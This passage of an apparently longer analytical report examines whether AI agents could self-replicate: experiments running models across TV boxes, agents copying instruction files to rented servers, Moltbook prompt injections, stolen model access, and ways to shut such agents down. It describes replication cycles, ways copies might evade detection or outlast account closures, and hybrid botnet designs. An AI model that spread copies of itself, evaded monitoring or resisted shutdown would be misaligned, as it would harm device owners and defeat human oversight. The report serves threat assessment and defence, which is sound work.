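Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet told TechTarget that spreading is harder on real company networks than in a laboratory, because real networks have inconsistent settings, old systems and various security tools. He is probably right about the security tools, but the old systems could just as well help a worm, since Conficker survived for years on such machines.

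It is also hard to say how easily the agents would be detected. The Toronto worm's designers deliberately left out any ability to hide, which a criminal would not do, and the worm produced patterns that monitoring software could look for. Palisade's agents also left signs, such as very large file transfers and heavy use of chips. But both are normal in a company that runs its own AI models, and the agents varied how they transferred and installed the files.

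Whether agents could find suitable hardware is almost as uncertain. Palisade told its agents which machine to target. In the Toronto test, five of the 33 machines (15%) stood in for computers with powerful chips, which must be a far higher share than in most offices. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that only a small fraction of Internet-facing servers can still run even a small capable model. Cheap household devices are far more common, but models small enough to run on them can't yet copy themselves reliably, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

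The longest of the Toronto runs lasted a week, and Palisade's chain lasted less than three hours. Over several months, owners would install patches and replace machines, and defenders would study the copies they caught. An agent that runs its own model would also be much harder to hide for years than Conficker was. At $1 to $2 an hour, a captured A100 is worth roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year, so its owner presumably uses it and would probably notice a copy running on it. Hintze expects the covert spread of a current large model to be easy to detect for a similar reason, though he adds that better hardware and algorithms may change this.

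## Anthropic's study of small models replicating on household devices

William Zhou and Daniel Freeman investigated whether rogue AI agents could run on cheap household devices such as television boxes. The owner of an expensive AI chip would probably notice a rogue agent running on it, but few people check what is running on their television box. Zhou and Freeman are safety researchers on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Their post of 12 October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describes what they call a weight-based replicator. Tom's Hardware explains that this is an agent that brings or downloads its own weights and runs them on the machines it reaches.

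A small model that copied itself between household devices would need no AI company or central server, so nobody could stop it by closing an account or seizing a machine. Zhou and Freeman concluded that small models may be months away from copying themselves in this way. But they tested the parts of the process separately, and no small model completed all of it.

### Running a model on fifteen television boxes

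A cheap TV box has too little memory for a capable model, so the researchers spread one model over several boxes. They bought 15 off-brand Android boxes for about $55 each and networked them, with each box doing a small slice of the work. The model, Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, has about 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for each token, which makes it faster than most models of its size.

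Together the boxes generated 0.39 tokens per second, which is extremely slow. Some security experts had argued that rogue models would be too big to move around and could not find enough computing power to run independently, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). The experiment answers this objection by showing that $825 worth of household hardware can at least run a medium-sized model.

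A cluster of hijacked boxes would probably be slower than the test cluster. The test boxes had 4 gigabytes of memory each, which Tom's Hardware calls a relative luxury for such devices. They also shared a local network, where messages arrive almost instantly. Few homes have 15 TV boxes, so a real cluster would have to link boxes in different homes over the Internet. If each token passes through the 15 boxes in turn and each transfer takes an extra 50 milliseconds, each token takes 0.75 seconds longer and the speed falls to about 0.30 tokens per second. Some ways of splitting a model need many more exchanges per token and would slow down much more.

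Boxes in people's homes also lose power or their connection. If each box is online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are online together only 46% of the time (0.95^15). The agents would therefore need spare boxes and a quick way to bring them in.

### Setting up on unfamiliar hardware

Mirai infected both routers and cameras, but people had to prepare a version of it for each type of processor, Michael Bailey points out in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*. Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote the fullest study of Mirai, thinks the prospect of AI doing that work is new.

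Zhou and Freeman tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. It had to get a model running on nine types of hardware without human help, and it succeeded on eight. The hardware ranged from small developer boards to Apple computers, a PC with a gaming graphics card and data-centre chips from Google and AMD. Most of it is far more powerful than a TV box. The test covered only the set-up, so it provides little evidence about whether the model could break into devices. Bailey told Engadget that he didn't find the demonstration compelling.

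In a related test, copies of the same model left notes for their successors. The first generation succeeded in 45% of attempts and the fifth in 84%, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. At those rates, a first-generation copy would need 2.2 attempts per success on average, and a fifth-generation copy would need 1.2. If every attempt takes equally long, the later copies would spread almost twice as fast.

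The Toronto researchers had not tested whether one copy's changes would help later copies. In Anthropic's study, the inherited notes did help, so a population of weak agents could get better at a task without the underlying model improving.

The task suited this kind of learning, however, because a type of computer stays the same while successive copies work out how to use it. Defenders adapt, so notes about last month's defences may be useless or misleading. Copies would also inherit their predecessors' mistakes, including any false notes that defenders planted.

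### Eight emulated devices and a model too large for them

To test the full cycle, the researchers built a sealed-off network of eight machines in Google's cloud, each imitating an Android device. They put an agent on one machine. The agent had to find another machine, get onto it, transfer the necessary files, start a model there and repeat the process.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. With only five trials, its true rate of reaching all eight could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models stronger than GLM-5.2 could also complete the cycle.

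But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device instead of copying itself. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so its weights alone would fill the memory of at least 250 of the TV boxes. Claude had similarly installed Qwen models in Palisade's experiment. If someone had switched off the server running GLM-5.2, the copies would have had only Llama to rely on and would presumably have stopped spreading.

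According to Tom's Hardware, none of the other open-weight models in the test completed the cycle unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The researchers had given the smaller models a way to ask a larger one for help, but the smaller models couldn't use it well. METR's definition of ARA requires an agent to recognise when its strategy has failed, and a model that can't ask for help sensibly probably doesn't meet that requirement either.

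The agent could also get in easily because every device had an open maintenance port that accepted commands without a password. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a partisan article hostile to the company, points out that Anthropic called this an "upper bound on real-world success".

This simplification is more realistic than it sounds, because Kimwolf got into many of its TV boxes through the same kind of port. But Kimwolf also had to get past home routers, which it did through residential proxies, and the test left out that step. An agent would have to do the same or attack the routers as well as the devices.

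### Total output and the speed of one line of reasoning

Zhou and Freeman used Kimwolf to estimate how much computing power a large network of such devices could provide. If 2 million devices formed clusters of 15, they could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model. The researchers put the combined capacity at roughly that of 40 Nvidia H100 chips.

The two numbers are compatible. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens per second each, 133,000 clusters generate about 52,000 tokens per second. Split across 40 H100s, that is about 1,300 tokens per second for each H100, which is plausible for a chip that serves many requests at once.

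Total output measures how much work the whole network can finish in a day, but not how soon any one piece of work will be ready. A model writes each token based on the tokens before it, so a second cluster can't write the second half of an argument while the first is still writing the first half. One cluster produces about 34,000 tokens a day, so a million-token line of reasoning takes about 30 days, however many other clusters there are.

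The table applies the same arithmetic to four jobs. The job sizes are illustrative, and the times don't include reading, which would add time to every job.

| Job | Tokens | Time on one cluster | Jobs finished per day by all clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short scam email | 300 | 13 minutes | 15 million |
| A moderately long technical task | 100,000 | 3 days | 45,000 |
| A long technical task | 1 million | 30 days | 4,500 |
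| An hour of human work, at 10 million tokens | 10 million | 297 days | 450 |

The last row uses the main assumption from the earlier calculation of human-equivalents. On that assumption, the network would do the work of 60 to 80 people, but a single cluster would take almost ten months to do a job that takes a person an hour. As with Kimwolf's devices, splitting the job among many clusters would speed it up only if its parts were independent.

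If defenders use a data-centre chip that writes 100 tokens per second for a single request, they can finish a million-token analysis in less than three hours, while a cluster of TV boxes needs a month. Defenders could study a captured copy, work out a countermeasure and distribute it before the replicator had finished analysing their previous one. Adaptation depends much more on the speed of a single analysis than on total output, so even a very large network would adapt poorly.

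The total computing power would also be inexpensive to rent. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour each, 40 H100s cost about $58,000 a month. Kimwolf's operators sold proxy bandwidth for $1,400 a month, so 42 customers would have covered that rent. A botnet owner who wanted to run AI models would do better to sell access to the boxes and rent H100s with the money. The income British police traced to Emotet would have been enough to rent about seven times as much computing power as 2 million TV boxes could supply.

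Anthropic's post also raises the idea that a replicator could cover its costs by selling inference through a freelancing service, according to TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says*. At the same rental price, a TV box would earn about 35 cents a year by selling its computing power. Its Internet connection is presumably worth much more, which would explain why Kimwolf's operators mostly sold that.

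Slow, free computing may still be better than none for an agent that has no money and can't pass an identity check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that Zhou and Freeman expect everyday devices to become more powerful while the models a replicator needs become smaller. Some new security cameras and video-conferencing systems already have chips designed to run small models. A tenfold increase in speed would cut the million-token job to three days and make 2 million devices equivalent to 400 H100s, still less than 4% of the 11,400 chips in the earlier fraud example.

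### Spreading over days instead of minutes

An agent has to get the model running on a cluster before the cluster can help spread the replicator. Anthropic estimated from the number of tokens used in the set-up tests that this would take 71 to 150 hours for the Gemma model at the speed of the TV boxes, and 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B. A conventional worm can start running on a new machine within seconds.

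Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting 2 million devices at 28 hours each would take about 6,300 agent-years. That is correct as a total amount of work, but the elapsed time would be much shorter because each new copy would also infect devices. If the number of infected devices doubled every 28 hours, going from one to 2 million would take 21 doublings, or about 25 days.

The Gemma clusters would take longer. Growing from one cluster to about 131,000 takes 17 doublings, or 50 to 106 days at 71 to 150 hours each. This assumes that every cluster immediately finds and breaks into 15 more vulnerable boxes and never loses one. The researchers expected a doubling time of days and compared the replicator to a slowly multiplying swarm of fruit flies.

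At these speeds, ordinary cleanup matters far more than it did for the Morris worm. Doubling every 71 to 150 hours corresponds to an infection rate b of 0.11 to 0.23 per day. In the quarantine experiment, the removal rate c for Mirai was about 0.25 per day even when nobody notified the customer. At that removal rate, R would be between 0.4 and 0.9, and the replicator would die out without an organised response.

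TV boxes may be much harder to clean, however. Restarting a device removes Mirai, but owners have to wipe or destroy a box to remove Kimwolf. If the average infection lasted 100 days, c would be 0.01 and R would be between 11 and 23, so whether the same replicator spreads or dies out could depend on whether it survives a restart. Even with infections that long, a cluster of 15 boxes would lose one about once a week, and it could keep working only if it detected the loss and found a replacement.

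Internet providers might notice the replicator before device owners do. It would have to move several gigabytes of weights onto new devices and keep the boxes in each cluster in contact. Tom's Hardware thinks this traffic would make it very easy to detect. That may be too optimistic, since a streaming box downloads gigabytes on an ordinary evening. Providers would have to check where the data came from and look for boxes that constantly exchange messages with boxes in other homes. Anthropic suggests that they do this and then quarantine infected customers.

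A replicator could avoid some of these delays by using AI only where it needs it. After one agent has worked out how to set up a model on a certain TV box, it can write an ordinary program that repeats the steps on every identical box. Tom's Hardware describes a hybrid in which conventional code does the routine work and a model handles the unexpected. The program could spread as fast as conventional malware while a few clusters worked on new types of device. Bailey similarly thinks a real AI botnet would probably install a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network, instead of copying the whole agent every time.

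The hybrid would be a more serious threat than the pure version because it needs so little thinking per infection. But most of its devices would follow orders from a few clusters, which is the same weakness that police exploited in Emotet. Zhou and Freeman's argument that there is no central point to shut off is therefore strongest for the pure version, which spreads more slowly.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

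Zhou and Freeman expect models small enough for cheap devices to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026. They based this on how quickly models with up to 30 billion parameters had improved on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score, and extended the trend. They added that small weight-based replicators "may be possible soon after", so the date applies to the ability and not to a working replicator.

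The forecast assumes that a small model with the same score as GLM-5.2 could also complete the replication test. This could make the forecast too early, because the index measures general ability, and a small model could match a large one on short questions but still lose track of a task that runs for many hours. The forecast could also be too late. Only one of the open-weight models in the test succeeded, so a score somewhat below GLM-5.2's might have been enough.

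Palisade's experiment suggests that the answer depends heavily on the task. In that experiment, Qwen3.6-27B, which is within Anthropic's size limit, copied itself in a third of its attempts, though on easy targets with data-centre chips. So five months before Anthropic's post, a model of this size could already complete a replication cycle on suitable hardware. Making small models more capable would help them complete the steps on household devices, but it wouldn't make the devices faster.

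Anthropic published the forecast less than twelve weeks before the forecast period ended, and the first reactions were opinions about the date rather than new tests. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have started to worry in the summer of 2027, though he said Anthropic's staff probably know more about unpublished research. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology preferred to treat the post as a hypothetical and said nobody knows how likely the scenario is. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineering professor at the University of Illinois, found the results unsurprising but warned that nobody had verified them independently.

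Researchers could fairly test the forecast by seeing whether a model with at most 30 billion parameters can complete the eight-device task alone, installing its own weights each time. Success would confirm Anthropic's claim about ability. To show that such a model was dangerous on household devices, researchers would also have to run it at the speed of those devices, on a network where some ports were closed and someone was removing the copies.

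If a small model reaches that level, its developer probably can't prevent people from using it this way. Canal said there are many ideas for building lasting safeguards into open-weight models but that none is robust so far. Working with the non-profit FAR.AI, EquiStamp found that almost any method of removing safeguards that a person could find through Google worked.

### Amodei's "persistent botnet"

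In September, a month before the post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much larger claim. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*, he wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" within 6 to 12 months. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. He was arguing that the industry should slow down, and cited the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

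The October post gives some support to the word "persistent", because a replicator spread over neglected household devices could be hard to eradicate, as Conficker was. It gives almost none to "the entire internet", because two million devices are a small part of the Internet, and Anthropic estimates that they would provide the computing power of 40 chips. Amodei may have had far more capable agents on far better hardware in mind. The post mentions models that break into data centres as a later possibility, but The Korea Times notes that the experiments did not demonstrate this.

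Experts had objected to Amodei's claim before the post appeared. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the Internet's diversity protects it, because its devices connect through millions of routers from different manufacturers, running different operating systems. This is a good reason to expect that no single flaw will give an attacker access to every device. But diversity offers less protection against agents that adapt to each machine, as Nicolas Papernot, who led the team that built the Toronto worm, points out in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026).

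John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, doubted that rogue agents could get enough computing power. Advanced chips are scarce, and he thought agents would need human help to get many of them. The TV-box experiment in effect tested this objection, and its results mostly support him. Household devices can supply some computing power without anyone's help, but far too little for what Amodei described. The agents would still have to rent chips or break into data centres.

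Neither objection rules out a disaster on a smaller scale. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that an attack wouldn't have to affect the whole Internet to be disastrous. In 2024, a faulty update from a single security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world (ETV Bharat, *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios*, 2026). Diversity offers little protection when many organisations depend on the same supplier. But that disruption ended once people repaired the machines. To gain lasting control, a botnet would have to sustain a similar disruption while people tried to stop it.

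### Exaggeration and the researchers' own limits

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the October post an interesting technical paper but saw signs of "vendor exaggeration". He doesn't think running a small model on cheap televisions amounts to a security crisis. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to publish warnings. It sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones such as GLM-5.2, and it filed to go public soon after the post. ETV Bharat reports that influential people in the White House and Silicon Valley have accused Anthropic and OpenAI of stoking fear to protect themselves from smaller rivals.

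These motives are a reason to check the results, but Anthropic's own researchers published the findings that most weaken the alarming claims: the estimate of 40 chips, the days of set-up time and the failures of the smaller models. They also wrote that no full rogue replicator exists yet, and that their estimate of how far one could spread was rough because it relied on one type of device and one past botnet. They were unsure what form replication would take, and suggested it might be a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices or a stronger model that breaks into data centres. Martin's criticism therefore applies more to the post's emphasis on "months away", and to Amodei's claim, than to the experiments.

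Bailey's objection is more fundamental. He questions whether the system Anthropic describes is really self-replicating, because a worm puts a complete copy of itself on each machine, whereas each TV box would hold only a fragment of the model. By the usual definition, a cluster that sets up another working cluster is still a replicator, even though no single box is. But Bailey is right that splitting the model across boxes changes the comparison with earlier worms. Two million infected boxes would make at most 133,000 agents, and each would depend on 15 devices continuing to work.

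Bailey expects to see self-replicating models, but thinks they will mainly change who does the work of building botnets and how much it costs. He recommends familiar remedies such as patches, good passwords and keeping devices isolated from each other, but it is hard to get people to use them on products like these. Anthropic points to the United Kingdom's ban on default passwords, which would have helped against Mirai. The ban would do less to protect a port that requires no password, or boxes people have already bought.

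In Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at Harvard, says that owners often can't patch cheap smart devices and have to replace them. He wants laws that make companies liable for unsafe products. He also says people could shut down a runaway AI, since it runs on equipment that needs electricity. Anyone can unplug a TV box, but 2 million owners would have to learn that their boxes were infected and care enough to act, and many owners of computers infected with Conficker did neither for years.

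## Agents that copy their instructions and rent someone else's model

A cheap television box is far too slow to run a capable model, but it can easily send requests to a model in somebody else's data centre. An agent that works this way doesn't need to copy model weights. It reproduces by copying its instructions and memory files to another machine, where the copy uses the same hosted model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay from early 2026, gives these agents their name. It predicts that they will appear sooner than replicators that copy their own weights, because they need much less skill, and that they will do less harm. They can think quickly, but they must pay for the model, and its provider can refuse to serve them.

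### Fifty kilobytes of text

The essay's main example is OpenClaw, a free program that turns a hosted model into a personal assistant. *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together* (Ma, 2026) describes it as useful for countless everyday tasks but also as a source of security risks. The owner pays for the model and may give the agent a credit card number or a browser logged in to a payment service. Text files, including one named SOUL.md, set out the agent's personality. A timer called the "heartbeat" wakes the agent every few hours to check for anything to do.

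The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another come to about 50 kilobytes, and anyone can download the rest of the program. Even an agent with a megabyte of accumulated notes could send them over a slow home connection in about a second. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, a million times as much as those notes.

In the essay's simplest case, a woman tells her agent to copy itself and goes to bed. The agent uses her account at a hosting company to rent a server, installs OpenClaw there, transfers its files and starts the copy. The copy is harmless because she asked for it and can switch it off. It becomes a problem if nobody is watching it or if it runs somewhere its owner can't reach.

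The essay credits the idea to the UK AI Security Institute, which had already considered such agents in RepliBench. A personality self-replicator doesn't need to obtain weights, but it may still face identity checks like the one that stopped every model in the RepliBench tests. One commenter on the essay had seen a similar weakness in ordinary use, where almost none of the agents he tried could get past the puzzles that websites use to block bots.

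An agent that rents a leading commercial model is hard to call weak, because it is about as capable as that model allows. It improves without effort when the developer releases a better version. But defenders can rent the same model, and the developer decides who may use it.

### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum that admitted only AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days, most of them apparently running on OpenClaw. They posted about their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

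Much of this was fake. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, or 88 agents per person. Gal Nagli of Wiz told his agent to register a million users, according to Fortune (2026). A flaw in the site also let people post as any agent they liked, and some of the most popular screenshots showed posts that never existed.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own posts from those that people had prompted. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person steps in at irregular times. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A result below 0.5 counted as autonomous and a result above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts were autonomous, 54.8%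 human-influenced, and the rest unclear. Li also traced six of the forum's most famous themes to the accounts that started them, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

The 15.3% figure is probably too low, because an agent can wake up and decide not to post. If it posts with a fixed probability p each time it wakes, the ratio is √(1 − p), which is above 0.5 whenever p is below 0.75. A fully autonomous agent that posted half the time would score about 0.71 and fall in the unclear group. But skipping posts this way can't push the ratio above 1, so Li's larger group needs another explanation, and human prompting is the obvious one.

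Li found further support in a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent's owner had to log it in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, a much higher share than in the forum as a whole. This shows that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but not quite that the owners were behind the posts. Three quarters of the accounts that had looked autonomous before the shutdown never reappeared in Li's data, presumably because nobody reconnected them.

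Money also made the evidence less reliable. A cryptocurrency linked to the excitement rose by 1,800%. Moltbunker, the project that prompted the essay on personality self-replicators, advertised a network on which agents could copy themselves beyond anyone's control. The essay's author thinks Moltbunker is probably a crypto scam, and a commenter who looked into it found no working demonstration. The author still takes the idea seriously because a real service of this kind would make the agents much harder to remove.

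### Did instructions spread between agents?

The agents on Moltbook read each other's posts, so a post could in principle act as a command. Edwards suggested that prompts which spread from agent to agent might become the next big security threat. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found language urging some action in 7,173 of 39,026 posts, or 18.4%. The count was based on particular words and phrases, so it would include harmless advice.

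Some posts were clearly hostile. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* reports that a review of the first 72 hours found 506 prompt injections, which are texts written to make a model treat them as orders. Some tried to make agents vote for posts or follow accounts. The count includes every attempt found, whether or not any agent obeyed.

Several signs suggest that most of them didn't. The most common response to the posts in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* was a neutral comment. Li found that the features of an original post faded quickly as agents replied to one another. In threads that autonomous agents had started, the half-life was 0.72 replies, so about 38% was left after one reply and 15% after two. Repetition on this forum isn't good evidence of contagion. Another study that Li cites found that about a third of all messages were copies of popular templates,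 but four accounts, posting within fractions of a second of each other, had produced 32% of all comments in Li's data until the site intervened.

The clearest case of many agents changing their behavior came from Moltbook itself. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) followed 1.3 million posts over 40 days, during which the site changed its instructions to agents six times. Agents ignored general advice such as "upvote good posts" until the site made it an explicit step in the checklist they were running. The instructions that worked came from one central file. Whoever controls such a file has something close to a botnet's command channel, and defenders could seize or correct it, as police did with Emotet's updates.

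Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that instructions were already spreading by themselves. It is also a poor test of a personality self-replicator, which can rent an empty server and start a copy there without having to persuade other agents.

### What an agent has to earn

Copying costs almost nothing, but every copy has running costs. An agent can pay its own way only if

daily income ≥ (tokens used × price per token) + hosting.

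Suppose, for illustration, that an agent uses 10 million tokens a day at $2 per million and pays $1 a day for hosting. It would cost $21 a day to run, or about $7,700 a year. A hundred copies would cost $2,100 a day, and they may be competing for the same work. The $5 million a year that British police traced to Emotet would pay for about 650 such agents, and METR's $200 million would pay for about 26,000.

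Whether $21 a day is a lot depends on how much work the agent can do with its tokens. If it needs 10 million tokens to do an hour of human work, as the earlier estimate of human-equivalents assumed, it has to charge $21 for that work to break even. In much of the world, hiring a person would cost no more. The break-even price would fall to $2.10 if the work took only 1 million tokens, and rise to $210 if it took 100 million. The essay predicts that agents will compete well because they can afford to work for much less than people, but this is true only for tasks they can do without wasting many tokens.

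An agent that is idle most of the time costs much less to run. If it wakes six times a day and uses 50,000 tokens each time, the model costs 60 cents a day and the total is $1.60. A hundred dollars would last it two months, or longer on one of the free hosting plans the essay mentions. It would earn and achieve very little in that time, but it would still exist if its circumstances improved.

There is little evidence that agents can earn even modest sums unaided. By early 2026, people were trying to make agents fund themselves through prediction markets, small freelance jobs, new cryptocurrencies and ordinary job applications, and one seller offered a guide to making money with OpenClaw. The essay reports that many of these attempts failed and some succeeded, but it gives no success rate and acknowledges that it is very hard to tell results from hype.

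Records of payments don't settle the question either. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 different Ethereum addresses on Moltbook and confirmed transactions for 3,529 of them. This shows that money moved through some of the wallets, but not that agents controlled them or took in more than they spent. The UK institute's tests also leave the question open, because the simulated people in them don't cancel payments or warn their friends.

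A convincing test would give an agent a small starting sum, charge it for every token and all its hosting, and give it no other help. For the population to grow, the average copy has to earn enough to cover its own costs and fund another copy. Occasional successes would not be enough, since an agent that made $500 from one lucky job and nothing afterwards would last about 24 days at $21 a day.

Some agents may never have to earn money, because people will pay to run them. One commenter thought OpenClaw's popularity had little to do with usefulness and that people were fascinated by having a "pet gremlin". The essay also describes a developer who wants to release self-copying agents into the wild because he likes the idea. A determined hobbyist can afford $21 a day. But a population that depends on donations can't grow beyond what its donors will fund, and investigators may be able to trace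 the payments.

### Stealing model access

The other way to meet the survival condition is to make somebody else pay. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes criminals who break into companies' cloud accounts and run AI models at the companies' expense. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases and ran up to $1 million in the worst. In several cases, the intruders switched on AI services that the victim had not been using.

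At $20 a day for tokens, $100,000 would run 5,000 agents for one day. A million dollars would run 50,000 agents for a day, or one agent for 137 years. But one thief made more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly a million dollars. In another case, a botnet made millions of requests in about 24 hours before the owner cancelled the stolen credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*.

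Theft on this scale is easy to notice, and agents that relied on it would have to find new access as fast as victims cancelled the old. An extra $20 a day on a large company's bill might go unnoticed for much longer. As with earlier replicators, stolen resources could support a small, inconspicuous population for a long time, but could support a large one only very briefly.

People ran these operations. Google saw some groups break into accounts and others resell the access through underground shops, for 10 cents to $25 per million tokens. One shop offered unlimited use for about $60 a month, or $2 a day. An agent that bought this plan and paid $1 a day for hosting could in theory run for $3 a day instead of $21. The shop also announced several outages, probably because victims had discovered the theft, and an agent would have no recourse when the service failed.

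Criminals have already combined stolen access with agents. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes a case in which they used it to run their own agent programs. In another case, an attacker built a system out of a coding chatbot, a prompt and some text files of instructions. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that the system collected thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours and dealt with technical problems without an operator. Like OpenClaw, it got its purpose from text files and its ability from somebody else's model.

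These cases make it plausible that an agent could carry out such a theft, but in each one a person chose the target, set up the program and collected the proceeds. Google has not described an agent that steals model access to keep itself running, which a self-supporting population would need to do repeatedly.

### Closed accounts and open-weight models

*Personality Self-Replicators* considers four main ways to shut such agents down, along with the ways agents might respond:

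- Hosting companies can switch off the servers. This works well if the agent uses an ordinary host and somebody has noticed it, but to the host it looks like any other small web program.
- Model providers can refuse to serve the agents. The agents can then turn to another provider.
- Banks and card companies can block payments. Cryptocurrency is harder to block, although a commenter points out that most transactions are traceable and that laundering money would be a tall order for an agent.
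- Defenders can exploit security flaws in the program that runs the agents. OpenClaw had many, but its developers were also fixing them quickly.

Model providers are in the strongest position to stop these agents. When the essay appeared, its author thought that only a few companies had models good enough for long independent tasks, so those companies could stop most of the first such agents by themselves. Google disabled accounts behind several of the campaigns it investigated, according to SecurityBrief US. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers eight months of criminal and other malicious uses of Claude. The company says it disrupted the activity in every case it describes, but the report can include only the cases it detected.

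Finding one agent among millions of customers is hard. A commenter estimated that providers together handle tens of trillions of tokens a day, so an agent using 10 million a day would account for at most about a millionth of the total. The timing of its requests might help identify it, since Li could detect the pattern left by a heartbeat from the times of posts alone, and a provider sees every request. But harmless OpenClaw agents have heartbeats too, so a provider that blocked the pattern would cut off paying customers. A rogue agent could also vary its timing.

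Closing an account also does limited damage if the agent can easily open another. If an agent's accounts last ten days on average and it needs one day to replace each one, it still runs 91% of the time. If it needs ten days, it runs half the time and may miss the work that pays its bills. Even imperfect identity checks help, because they make each replacement slower and more expensive.

Open-weight models make it harder for providers to cut off an agent. Many companies can host the same open model, so an agent that one rejects can try the next. Its 50 kilobytes of text will work with a different model, though perhaps not as well, since the new model may be less skilled or follow instructions differently. One commenter predicted in the spring of 2026 that open models would match that season's best commercial ones within six to nine months. He thought this would matter for willingness as well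 as skill. Anyone can retrain an open model to be less careful, whereas he believed that leading commercial models were not inclined to do what a rogue agent would need. His own OpenClaw agent kept asking for permission.

The open models of autumn 2026, such as the GLM-5.2 that Anthropic tested, are a much better fallback than those envisioned in the essay. But an agent that rents GLM-5.2 still has to pay a company that can refuse its business. Running the model itself would take more than a terabyte of memory, so the agent could no longer copy itself so easily. For now, an agent can't easily use a leading model without either depending on a supplier or becoming harder to copy.

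However, cutting off every account wouldn't delete the agents. Their files could sit on a forgotten server at almost no cost until a person or another agent restarted them. A personality self-replicator needs much less than Emotet did to return, because its files are tiny and the rest of the program is public.

### Selection for fast, cheap copying

Unlike copied weights, an agent's text files change whenever it adds a note, so its copies can differ and pass those differences on to their own copies. The essay's author expects agents that are better at surviving and spreading to become more common over time. Agents could also deliberately rewrite their own files or borrow useful parts from each other, so improvements needn't depend on chance.

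One commenter argued that selection would favour agents that make many cheap copies over agents that look after a few. He imagined a parent agent with enough cryptocurrency to buy 500 million tokens. At 10 million tokens a day, a single copy given everything would have 50 days to find an income, while a hundred copies given 5 million tokens each would have half a day. Current agents are bad at holding on to their money, so the single copy might well lose it all to a thief. If the single copy has a 40% chance of becoming self-supporting and each of the hundred has a 1% chance, the hundred have a 63% chance of producing at least one survivor, as long as their fates are independent. The commenter recognised that most of this advantage disappears if the same trick can empty all their wallets.

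These agents would probably be an unimpressive nuisance. The commenter expected them to run clumsy scams and spend the proceeds on tokens, most of them wasted. Selection favors agents that copy themselves, and an agent that spends its money on new copies has less left for long plans. According to the essay, many evolutionary lineages also die out. The dispute over takeover is partly about whether selection could still produce something far more dangerous.

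The same commenter compared half-hearted countermeasures to an unfinished course of antibiotics, because they would kill the easy cases and leave the resistant ones to multiply. He concluded that defenders should not use a measure unless they are reasonably sure it will remove every replicator within its reach. That seems too strong. A measure that brings R below 1 makes the population shrink even if many agents survive the first day, and defenders can add another measure before the survivors recover. The comparison better supports a warning against stopping early, which is how defenders lost the Srizbi botnet.

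Several commenters thought that incompetent replicators might be useful as early warnings. People would get practice at finding and removing them, and would see that AI agents can act against their owners' wishes. Incompetent agents might also use up the easiest opportunities for fraud before more capable ones arrived. One commenter hoped that defences would not be too good at first, so that the public would be properly alarmed. Another replied that a warning has little value if people could have prevented the harm and chose not to. People also might not take the warning seriously, because agents that make ridiculous mistakes are easy to laugh at.

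Developers could learn much of this without waiting for an outbreak. The essay proposes testing whether an agent can set up and fund its own hosting, keep itself running for a week and make further copies. It also proposes measuring how often the agent tries to do so without being asked. The author put the chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026 below 20%, not counting scams that people start, and expected to keep revising that estimate.

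## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: what numbers and coordination added

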